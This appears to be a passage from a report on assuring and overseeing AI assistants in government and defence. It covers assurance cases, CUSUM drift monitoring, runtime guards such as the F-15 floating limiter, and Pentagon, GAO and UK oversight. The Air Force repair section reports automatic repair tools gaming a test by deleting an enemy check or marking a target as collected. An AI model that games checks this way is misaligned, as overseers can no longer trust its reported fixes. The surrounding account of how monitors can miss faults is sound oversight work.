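The best estimate is that 4% of drafts contain a serious error and officers miss 20% of those, which leaves serious errors in 0.8% of issued plans. The supporting claims instead use the 95% upper confidence limits, 6.4% and 28%, which multiply to about 1.8%. The case therefore supports a limit of 2% but not 1%, if the warrants hold.

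The warrant for the third claim is that the assistant in use behaves like the one in the test. Testers gave it an empty memory, but in service it keeps notes on earlier plans. Suppose most of a battalion is on leave in the assistant's second week, and the assistant notes that the battalion needs little fuel. A month later the battalion goes on exercise, and the assistant uses that note and plans half the fuel the battalion needs. The trucks are within their load limits and the roads are open, so the checking program passes the draft. The officer sees the same fuel figure as last month and approves the draft.

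Stored notes can thus make errors more common and harder to notice. If 10% of drafts contained a serious error and officers missed half of them, 5% of issued plans would contain a serious error. More tests with an empty memory would not reveal the problem. The brigade could clear the memory before each plan and lose the benefit of the notes, or it could load the assistant with six weeks of notes from a past exercise, repeat the test, and limit the claim to six weeks. When evidence cannot be obtained, Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which approval expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

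Giving an assurance argument an expiry date does not fit well with traditional practice. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, explain that engineers usually write the argument before a system enters service and do not expect to update it often. Having to change it later implies that it was invalid from the start. For an assistant with a growing memory, however, an argument that nobody revises is more worrying than one that changes.

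### Confirmation bias and paperwork

A neat table like the one above can also hide bad work. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, an inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave examined its safety case (an assurance case about safety). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

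The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues that the method itself encourages such failures, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The supply assistant's developers could pick 300 easy tasks, plant 100 obvious errors and fill in the same table with better numbers. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

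*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) also states that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This is weak evidence against the method, since drilling at sea is dangerous anyway and an industry may adopt safety cases because of a bad accident.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Writing the outline first, as Tate proposes, should help a little, because it commits developers to a standard before they see the results. Notation matters too. Mesmer and colleagues point out that most engineers draw their cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has no place for conflicting evidence or opinions, whereas a Toulmin diagram can show both.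 An agency could also have someone outside the project choose the test tasks and write the rebuttals.

Nobody has good evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Habli and colleagues note that the same is true of most safety activities, so this is no reason to prefer test reports alone. A NASA researcher was still working towards hypotheses about the efficacy of safety cases in 2020 (Graydon, *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*), which suggests that the field had not yet agreed on what to test.

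An experiment could easily test whether assurance cases help officials find flaws in evidence. Researchers could give two groups of officials the same evidence about an assistant, including one serious flaw, such as a test run while the assistant's memory was empty. One group would get the test reports alone, and the other would get them with an assurance case. The researchers would count how many officials in each group found the flaw and how many approved the assistant anyway. They would also need to repeat the comparison with evidence that had no serious flaw, to check whether assurance cases simply make officials more likely to reject an assistant.

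## Monitoring, limiting and retesting the assistant in service

If the brigade approves its supply assistant for six weeks, a misleading note could spoil the plans in the second week, so someone has to monitor the assistant between tests. They have to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, find its cause, then correct it and retest the assistant. The brigade can make these tasks easier by limiting how much the assistant can change.

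### Telling a real change from chance

The benefits office's assistant gets 1% of cases wrong, and the office wants to know quickly if that rises to 3%. Its experts judge 20 randomly chosen cases a day, or 400 in a month of 20 working days. If the error rate is still 1%, they should find about four failures a month. Finding seven may mean the assistant has got worse, but they would find seven or more in about one month in nine even if it hadn't changed.

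The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, doesn't wait for the end of the month. It comes from factory quality control, and surgeons now use it to watch their complication rates. After each judged case, it updates a running score:

S = max(0, S + x)

A failure makes x positive, a success makes it negative, and the office raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, describe the usual way to choose x. It is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result at the bad rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

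x for a failure = ln(0.03 / 0.01) = 1.10

x for a success = ln(0.97 / 0.99) = −0.02

One failure therefore outweighs about 50 successes. While the true failure rate is 1%, S tends to fall and stays near zero. At 3%, it rises by about 0.013 per case on average, so it takes roughly 300 cases, or 15 working days, to reach a threshold of 4. The exact average is nearer 260 cases, because S can't fall below zero. This floor at zero also stops a long run of successes from hiding a later decline. Simpler charts that plot a running total of failures above expectation have no such floor. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) reports simulations in which CUSUM detected changes in surgeons' results better than one of these charts did.

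A lower threshold brings the alarm sooner but also causes more false alarms. These are approximate averages:

| Threshold | Judged cases before the alarm, after a rise to 3% | Judged cases between false alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 260 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 340 | 24,000 |

If 20 cases are judged each day, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once in 20 months, which most offices could tolerate. The 15-day delay in detecting the higher error rate is more worrying, because an office that handles 1,000 cases a day would produce about 300 extra wrong answers before anyone reacts. Judging 60 cases a day would cut the delay to five days but triple the judging work.

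The scores above are suited to detecting a jump in the failure rate to 3%. If the rate rose only to 1.5%, S would still tend to fall, and the office might not get an alarm for a very long time. To detect a change that small, the office would have to choose different scores and judge many more cases.

A run of complicated pension claims could also set off the alarm, even if the assistant had not changed. Cordier and colleagues allow for this by giving each operation its own expected risk, estimated from a separate set of patients. If the office did the same to detect a tripling of the odds of failure, a correct answer would lower S by 0.18 in a case with an expected failure rate of 10%, but by only 0.01 in one with a rate of 0.5%.

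### The cost of judging cases

To use CUSUM, someone has to judge which answers were wrong. At ten minutes a case, judging 20 cases a day takes an expert more than three hours. Some failures are also discovered late. For example, the office may not learn that it wrongly refused a claim until the claimant wins an appeal months later.

Some signals can be monitored without an expert, such as the length of answers, the share of requests the assistant refuses and the tools an agent calls. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on signals from an agent's behaviour. It fits the monitor only to healthy runs, so nobody has to label failures. The monitor raises an alarm when a new run differs too much from the healthy ones. An alarm shows only that the agent's behaviour is unusual, so a new and better way of working could also raise one.

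Ordinary code can check a few things exactly. The same paper suggests requiring every figure an agent states to trace back to a result it received from a tool. This check would catch an invented fuel level in a supply plan but would miss a real but outdated one from last month.

A model judge is cheaper than an expert, but its supplier may replace it without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, therefore monitors its own judge. After each run it records which judge it used, the average scores and the share of low scores, and compares them with earlier runs. Its developers had found that modest changes in the prompt or response format moved the accuracy of one judge, OpenAI's o3, by about 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other judges were affected more. An office can tell a change in the judge from a change in the assistant by having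 the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers that experts have marked.

### How well monitoring works so far

There is little published evidence about assistants in real use. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and in its coding style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Posts on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and according to the paper, no monitoring system had raised an alarm. Many monitors count crashes and error messages, so they miss a decline in answer quality that causes neither.

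Experimental results look better. Richard and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which monitors with adaptive thresholds detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift and sudden rises in cost, faster than monitors with fixed thresholds. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single answer to detect when a model starts making things up. A version that learned its scores from data raised the alarm after an average of 11 to 13 tokens (word fragments), compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. But this average covers only the hallucinations it caught, and the paper puts the theoretical minimum at 1.3 tokens.

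Few organisations seem to use such methods. Richard and colleagues describe drift detection in deployed systems as scarce. Research on testing AI has mostly covered testing during development, according to a review of more than 200 papers by Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023) in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, a report for the Pentagon's test office.

An agency can test its own monitor without waiting for better studies. It can feed the monitor answers from an assistant it has deliberately made worse, for example by giving it last year's rules, and count how many cases go by before the monitor raises an alarm.

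### Finding the cause

When an alarm goes off, the office can swap one part at a time to find out whether a change in the model, the stored notes or the cases caused it. Suppose the January model with January's notes gets 5 of 500 fixed questions wrong. The new model with January's notes gets 6 wrong, and the January model with today's notes gets 15. The notes are then the likely cause. The office can run this comparison only if it saved the old notes and the supplier still offers the old model.

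The office could find the bad note by removing half of the notes, repeating the test, and continuing to halve the suspect part, which takes about ten rounds for 800 notes. This works if a single note causes the fault, but several notes that are harmless alone may cause it together. The assistant may also behave differently between runs because a database or another tool has returned something new. Richard and colleagues describe software that records everything an agent received during a run and replays it later, so that testers can change one note while the rest stays the same, although the software can replay only what it recorded.

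Someone then has to decide whether the change was a fault. If the law on savings changed in April, the assistant should answer some questions differently from how it did in January.

### Correcting the fault and measuring again

Deleting the bad note may not be enough. The brigade's assistant might have copied "this battalion needs little fuel" into a monthly summary, which another agent might have used to reserve trucks. The brigade could restore the memory from a copy made before the mistake, but would lose everything useful the assistant had stored since. Richard and colleagues describe an early alternative that records which summaries, copies and actions depend on each note, so that a correction can follow the links, though in a fast operation it may still come too late to stop the trucks.

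Repairs can introduce new faults. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019) describes a method for identifying, before a system repairs itself, which of its verified properties the repair would put at risk. It also reports a trial of automatic repair tools on a small program in which a traveller has to collect targets. One proposed repair removed the check for enemies, and another simply marked the target as collected. Retesting only the failed cases would encourage repairs like these, so testers should add new cases and repeat the old safety tests.

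After the correction, the office has a different assistant and needs a new baseline. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statistical guarantees may likewise have to be suspended and rebuilt after a lasting change. A new baseline is expensive because it takes many expert judgements. If experts judge 1,000 cases and find 10 failures, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

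An office can compare the assistant's results with last month's to catch sudden changes, but it also needs a fixed baseline from the last full test to catch slow ones. A failure rate that grows by a tenth each month rises from 1% to 3.1% in a year, without ever looking much worse than the month before.

### Limiting what can change

Each way of keeping an assistant stable makes it less useful:

| Measure | Benefit | Cost |
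|---|---|---|
| Stop it learning | Its habits stay as tested | It repeats mistakes that users have already corrected |
| Fix the model version | No surprise updates until the supplier retires it | The office goes without improvements and repairs |
| Clear its memory after each case | Old notes can't affect new cases | Staff have to explain the background again |
| Keep a separate memory for each team | A bad note stays in one team | So does a useful one |
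| Release updates in stages | A bad update reaches few people | Good updates arrive late, and the office supports two versions |
| Retest on a fixed set of questions | Cheap comparisons over time | The set goes out of date, and developers may tune the assistant to it |

Freezing an assistant can be dangerous if its surroundings change. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist who had run a DARPA programme on machines that keep learning, called frozen AI "brittle to change" and easy to attack at the workshop ARLIS reported on. She said adaptive systems are smarter but impossible to predict. I think a frozen assistant is still the better choice for most government offices, because they can plan a monthly update of the rules. The case for learning in the field is stronger for a jamming system whose enemy changes tactics within hours.

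Richard and colleagues mention designs that freeze the parts that take actions and let only selected parts adapt. They also suggest keeping a frozen twin, an exact copy of the approved system with its original memory. Testers regularly give the twin and the system in service the same sample of real requests and compare the results. They don't need correct answers to do this, so the comparison takes little work, but it doesn't show which system is right, and the twin will often be wrong after a change in the law.

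Staged release probably prevents the most harm for the effort it takes. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%, and the experts still judge 20 cases a day. If the whole office gets the update at once, there will be about 300 extra wrong answers in the 15 days before the alarm. If the update handles only 50 of the 1,000 daily cases, and the experts take their sample from those 50, there will be about 15 in the same period. However, staged release does little to catch faults that depend on the assistant's memory, because a fault that needs six weeks of notes won't appear in a two-week trial.

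### A simple guard around a system that learns

Runtime assurance lets the complex system change and puts a simpler, trusted check between it and the outside world. In the 2000s NASA used this approach on a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network that learned during flight adjusted the controls to compensate for damage, such as a jammed tail surface. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, shows that the network ran on a separate processor. The conventional controller ran on four redundant channels.

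*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team made this safe. The worst failure they expected was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that swings a control surface towards its limit. Their first guard monitored measurements such as speed, altitude and the angle of the wings to the airflow. If any measurement left its permitted range, the aircraft returned to conventional control.

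In a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up, this guard switched the network off at 6 g, six times the force of gravity. By then it was too late, and momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the sideways force never reached the limit, so the guard did nothing. The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which watches the network's commands and can act before the aircraft responds:

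1. The limiter sets a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window follows the command, but only slowly.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window. The limiter then holds it to the window's speed, tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command keeps pushing for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller takes over.

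With the limiter, the peak fell to about 2.3 g. The team tested it by inserting a hardover at every half second of a simulated manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 tests. The limiter had the same trade-off as CUSUM, and in a few tests it was too sensitive and switched the network off almost at once. A damaged aircraft also needs large corrections, which tight limits would block, so the team used a narrow window before a failure and different settings during and after it.

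The safety argument now depends on the limiter, the conventional controller and the switch between them, which stay the same from flight to flight, rather than on what the network has learned. The learning part is also easier to replace as a result. The US Air Force and DARPA later let machine learning fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, within tight constraints. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s, and its core stayed the same when engineers upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

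A guard that limits sudden commands prevents disasters but doesn't make the system useful. In Bosworth's flight results, the network reduced unwanted motion when engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. However, with the network on, the pilot's corrections tended to make the aircraft oscillate, because pilot and network were both adapting to the same fault. Limiting sudden commands would not have revealed this problem beforehand.

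### Why advice is harder to limit

NASA's engineers could express the danger as a number because they knew how much force the airframe could bear. Sensors measured that force many times a second, and the conventional controller could take over immediately.

Some advice can be limited in a similar way. A program can block any supply plan that would leave a unit with less than two days' water, whatever the assistant has learned. But no sensor detects when an answer misleads a pensioner who left some rental income out of the question.

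A floating limiter for advice could send a plan to a senior officer whenever its fuel figure differs sharply from last month's. It would pass the faulty plan for the battalion on exercise, because the plan's fuel figure is unchanged even though the battalion needs twice as much. To catch that error, the limiter would need the exercise schedule and a rule for estimating fuel needs from activities. If the brigade added enough such rules, it would have built a second planner. ARLIS includes a warning from the chief scientist of the Pentagon's test office that safety monitors need testing too.

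The benefits office also has a weaker fallback than the F-15, whose conventional controller was always running and did not lose its ability to fly the aircraft. If the office switches its assistant off, caseworkers have to take over, perhaps after a year in which they have rarely consulted the manual. The office could keep them in practice by having each of them work without the assistant one day a month, which would also provide a fresh comparison group.

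### Approving changes in advance

Full approval of every update can take so long that developers stop improving the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for planned changes along with the device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer that keeps to the plan needs no new approval for the planned changes. The guidance covers both updates that people install and updates that software makes automatically.

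The law also covers new devices that a manufacturer submits for approval as equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the FDA requires a comparison of the new device with the version it originally approved. Otherwise each generation could be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

The benefits office could borrow the idea for its assistant, although the medical rules don't apply to it. Its plan might allow monthly updates to the rules database if the assistant then answers a secret set of questions accurately enough and caseworkers still catch planted errors. A replacement model is harder to plan for, because an office that rents a model doesn't know what the supplier will change, whereas a device manufacturer usually decides how its software will change. The office could promise to run the same tests on any new version, but its plan still wouldn't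 describe the change itself. Stored notes are hard to plan for too, since nobody decides their contents in advance.

The agency can put an expiry date on its approval to cover changes that nobody can describe in advance. A date alone is crude, because an assistant may collect anywhere from ten to ten thousand notes in six weeks. The brigade could let approval lapse after six weeks, after 500 new notes or at the first CUSUM alarm, whichever comes first. Richard and colleagues point to similar triggers in aviation and nuclear power, but say that nobody has yet settled how much an agent's behaviour must change before the agent needs a new approval.

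Shorter approvals limit the harm from changes that the monitor misses. If such a change adds 20 wrong answers a day and can happen at any time, a retest every 20 working days will find it after an average of ten days and about 200 wrong answers. With a retest every 60 working days, the average is about 600 wrong answers. A retest of 500 questions at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours of expert time, so a busy office will be tempted to renew the approval without one. The expiry date is effective only if the assistant stops working when nobody has retested it.

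## Who decides that the evidence is enough

The brigade's supply assistant stops working after six weeks unless somebody renews its approval. The person who renews it rarely runs the tests, relying instead on reports from several groups of specialists who look for different faults. When one group finds no faults, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the assistant has none.

### Four stages of approval

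In US defence, a new system normally goes through developmental testing, operational testing, a security authorisation and a fielding decision. The stages can overlap, and some systems skip one. For the supply assistant they might look like this:

| Stage | Who carries it out | Main question | A fault it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The developer and the office buying the system | Does it work as designed, and what needs fixing? | The assistant confuses litres with gallons |
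| Operational testing | A separate test organisation, with ordinary users | Can a real unit do its job with it? | Tired officers approve plans with too little water |
| Security authorisation | An official who accepts the security risk | Can it hold the data safely? | Outsiders could read the brigade's stock levels |
| Fielding decision | A senior official responsible for the programme | Is it good enough, given need, cost and known faults? | None, because it relies on the other three |

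Developmental tests come first because faults are cheapest to fix then. In the foreword to the Department of Defense's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Christopher Collins, the official in charge, recommends testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming early to avoid costly rework. This is good advice, since a team that first measures reliance at the end can do little about a problem except warn users. But the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an official introduction to the subject, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

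Operational testers should not depend on the developer. Under the Department of Defense's manual for this stage, they keep test data that shares no items with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. For the supply assistant, this data might come from another brigade's exercises. The testers also examine whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Each programme has to decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. Testers have to support ways of returning to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

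These rules would deal with many of the problems that arise when assistants change. But the manual excludes generative AI, so nobody has to follow them for an assistant that runs on a language model. Testers would also struggle to follow some of them. For example, under the manual testers should seek access to a model's training data and internal parameters, which the supplier of a commercial model may well refuse.

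The security authorisation, known as an authorisation to operate, concerns a different risk. The official who grants it wants to know where the system stores data, who can reach the data and how an attacker might get in. A supply assistant that runs in a guarded data centre, encrypts every message and records every login could pass this review while calculating deliveries with twice the real capacity of a fuel truck. A battalion relying on those calculations could run out of fuel.

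An official deciding whether to field an assistant may reasonably accept a fault that the testers have found. If the assistant handles desert roads badly, the brigade can restrict it to other roads. But the official can impose such limits only if somebody has found and recorded the fault.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest assistant is GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial language models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On launch day, a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's computers, and some staff had not known the platform was coming, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By the end of August 2026, it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. In September, it passed 2 million users in a single week,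 according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside its own environment and does not train on it.

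That is decent evidence that a contracting officer can paste a confidential bid into ChatGPT without exposing it to outsiders, but it is no evidence that ChatGPT will summarise the bid correctly.

Much of what the Pentagon has publicised about GenAI.mil concerns its security and how many people use it. A contracting officer would also need to know how often each model misses a clause, and a figure for Gemini would not apply to Grok. High use is a poor substitute for these error rates, because people may use a tool that their superiors promote, and Colorado's unemployment officials liked an assistant that did not improve their work. Usage may still decide the platform's future. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to measure how much staff use AI systems and how much the systems help the mission, and made the results the main basis for future funding (Department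 of War, 2026; the name is the administration's term for the Department of Defense). The effect on the mission is the right thing to measure, but measuring it requires a comparison with people who don't have the tool, whereas software can count users automatically.

In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) describes officials using the platform for reports that Congress relies on to oversee them.

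Staff also build their own agents on GenAI.mil without writing code. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding*, these agents run about 180,000 sessions a week. Popular ones draft after-action reports, analyse imagery and review financial documents. Each agent has its own instructions and perhaps its own files, so it needs to be tested separately even if thousands of agents share one model. If an expert spends ten minutes on each question, a 300-question test takes 50 hours per agent, and testing 1,000 agents would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 working years. The department can't test every agent this way. It could let staff experiment with agents that tidy up meeting minutes, and require a test before more than, say, 50 people use an agent to interpret imagery.

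### Agent Network

A mistake matters more in Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's AI office is leading the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The software does not select or strike targets by itself, and the department promises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision.

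The announcement also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It gives no test results, user numbers or standard that the system must meet, which is normal for a press release but leaves outsiders with nothing to assess. Some results may have to stay secret, but the department could publish what kinds of tests it runs, and who runs them, without helping an enemy.

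Testers can check the promise that commanders will stay in charge. Formal authority alone does not show this, since Patriot crews had it in 2003 when their batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Testers could plant options based on outdated or misidentified targets, deliver them at the pace expected in real operations, and count how many the commanders catch.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. The Pentagon's operational test manual excludes the technology these agents probably run on, so testers have to design much of the evaluation themselves. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January memo gave the project and six other "pace-setting projects" six months to produce a first demonstration with users.

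### New models within 30 days

The same memo directs the AI office to get the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracts and security authorisations. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

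Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. For example, four experts could judge 3,000 answers in just over three weeks. A fair comparison of staff with and without the new model would be harder to fit in. The department would also have to prepare questions, graders and a secret test set before the model came out. Security may currently be a tighter limit than testing. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil, but it took almost nine months.

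President Trump signed a later directive on AI in national security on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay", but it also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The military and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for this work, including methods for keeping high-security systems reliable after fielding. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the directive as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That is a fair description of its tone, but an agency that followed the whole directive would still have to do a lot of testing.

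A clause in the directive requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, a supplier can't quietly replace the model behind an assistant. But a supplier might not consider a small update material, even if it makes the assistant worse at one kind of question, so the contract should require notice of every change and let the agency decide whether it matters. Memory needs a separate rule, because an assistant can store new notes without the supplier modifying anything.

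Congress has set a slower timetable. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces a law that requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The framework has to match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use and include time periods for validating models, which could become expiry dates. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in a year and be one whose security failure would do serious harm, among other conditions. GenAI.mil easily has enough users. If it meets the other conditions, it might not be assessed until two years after its launch, when the department may have replaced the original models many times.

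### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of the most important programmes and approves their test plans. The director's office doesn't develop the systems, so it has little reason to overstate how well they work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the order to an internal review that found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons.

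Hegseth's order left the Pentagon's testing office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. The office had previously been allowed 126 civilians, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and it lost its contractors within seven days. Hegseth expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year.

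The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021 (Military Times). Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled. Despite the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. This comparison understates the change because it leaves out contractors.

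The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff mentioned electronic warfare, where systems that learn are hard to test. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

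Programmes can also bypass the office. In February 2026 its list covered 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding. Staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such tracks to avoid tests that the law requires. As far as the published accounts show, GAO did not find that they were doing so on a large scale, but an overworked office would have trouble noticing if they were.

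The office that promotes responsible use of AI was also short of people. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO audit published that October and reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. At the time the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Individual services and agencies do most of the testing, but the office's three staff are supposed to supply guidance and tools to everyone else.

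Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that a council for sharing problems and solutions had also stopped meeting, from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO found that officials from four parts of the department ran into problems during that time that they could have discussed there. The department agreed to fix the council and the staffing.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for three of the projects were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but this uncertainty is worrying for any assistant that learns.

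Independence is also a problem. Since August 2025, the AI office has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who approves the developmental test strategies of some of the largest programmes and runs the board that can waive rules. The AI office leads Agent Network, and under the new law it also heads the team that will write the standard for assessing AI models. Its staff should help to write the standard because they know the technology best. But somebody who doesn't have to deliver Agent Network on time should judge whether it meets the standard, and the operational test office is the obvious candidate.

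### Civil agencies in the United States

Civil agencies work under memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an assessment of its likely effects. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. If a supplier won't reveal how its model works, the agency can test the model by asking it questions and examining the answers.

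These rules depend on how a system is used rather than on its technology, so they cover language models. The phrase "principal basis" is difficult to apply. The invented benefits office could argue that caseworkers decide every claim and that its assistant only informs them. Planting errors in the assistant's answers would test this claim. If caseworkers catch only one wrong answer in ten, the assistant's output is the principal basis of their decisions, even if their job descriptions say otherwise. The agency makes this judgement about its own system, and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing, so an agency in a hurry has some room to exempt itself.

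The memo does not cover national security systems. NSPM-11 called for a separate policy for these by early September 2026, to be as consistent with the civil rules as is "appropriate". The Department of Defense is also exempt from submitting an inventory of its AI uses, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI at federal agencies. Outsiders can therefore find out more about which assistants a welfare agency uses than about which ones the department uses.

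The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the largest public health system in the country, shows how civil oversight can fall short. Its AI uses grew in number between 2023 and 2024, and it told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal policies and hiring people with the right skills. In January 2026 its inspector general published a preliminary memo on two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinicians could use with patients' health information. The inspector general found that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who approved the tools had not coordinated with the department's centre for patient safety.

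This finding means that the department would have struggled to find out whether the tools had harmed anyone, not that they had. Suppose a chat tool leaves one drug out of a patient's summary, and a doctor notices and adds it. If she has nowhere to report the omission, nobody can tell whether it was a single slip or one of 400 that month. A hospital already collects reports of falls and medication errors, so it could add a category for AI errors at little expense. Such reports would still miss the errors that doctors overlook, so the department would also need to check a random sample of summaries.

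New York's auditors found a similar problem when they examined the MyCity chatbot. Both organisations had put an assistant into use without a reliable way to count its mistakes. Both audits came late, after people had started to depend on the tools, but they were still much better than no audit.

### Britain and the European Union

The British Ministry of Defence set out its rules in November 2024 in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Each major part of the ministry has to appoint a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and the riskier the project, the more senior the person who has to approve it. Teams also have to plan verification and validation across the system's life.

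The British directive is strongest on who must decide, and the American manual is more specific about what testers should measure. An agency needs both, so that a named officer has the authority to decide and a decent test report to base the decision on. Both documents are internal rules, so a ministry that ignores its own rules answers mainly to its superiors, auditors and legislature.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. One reason is that each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply to a planning assistant that an army later lends to a civil emergency service.

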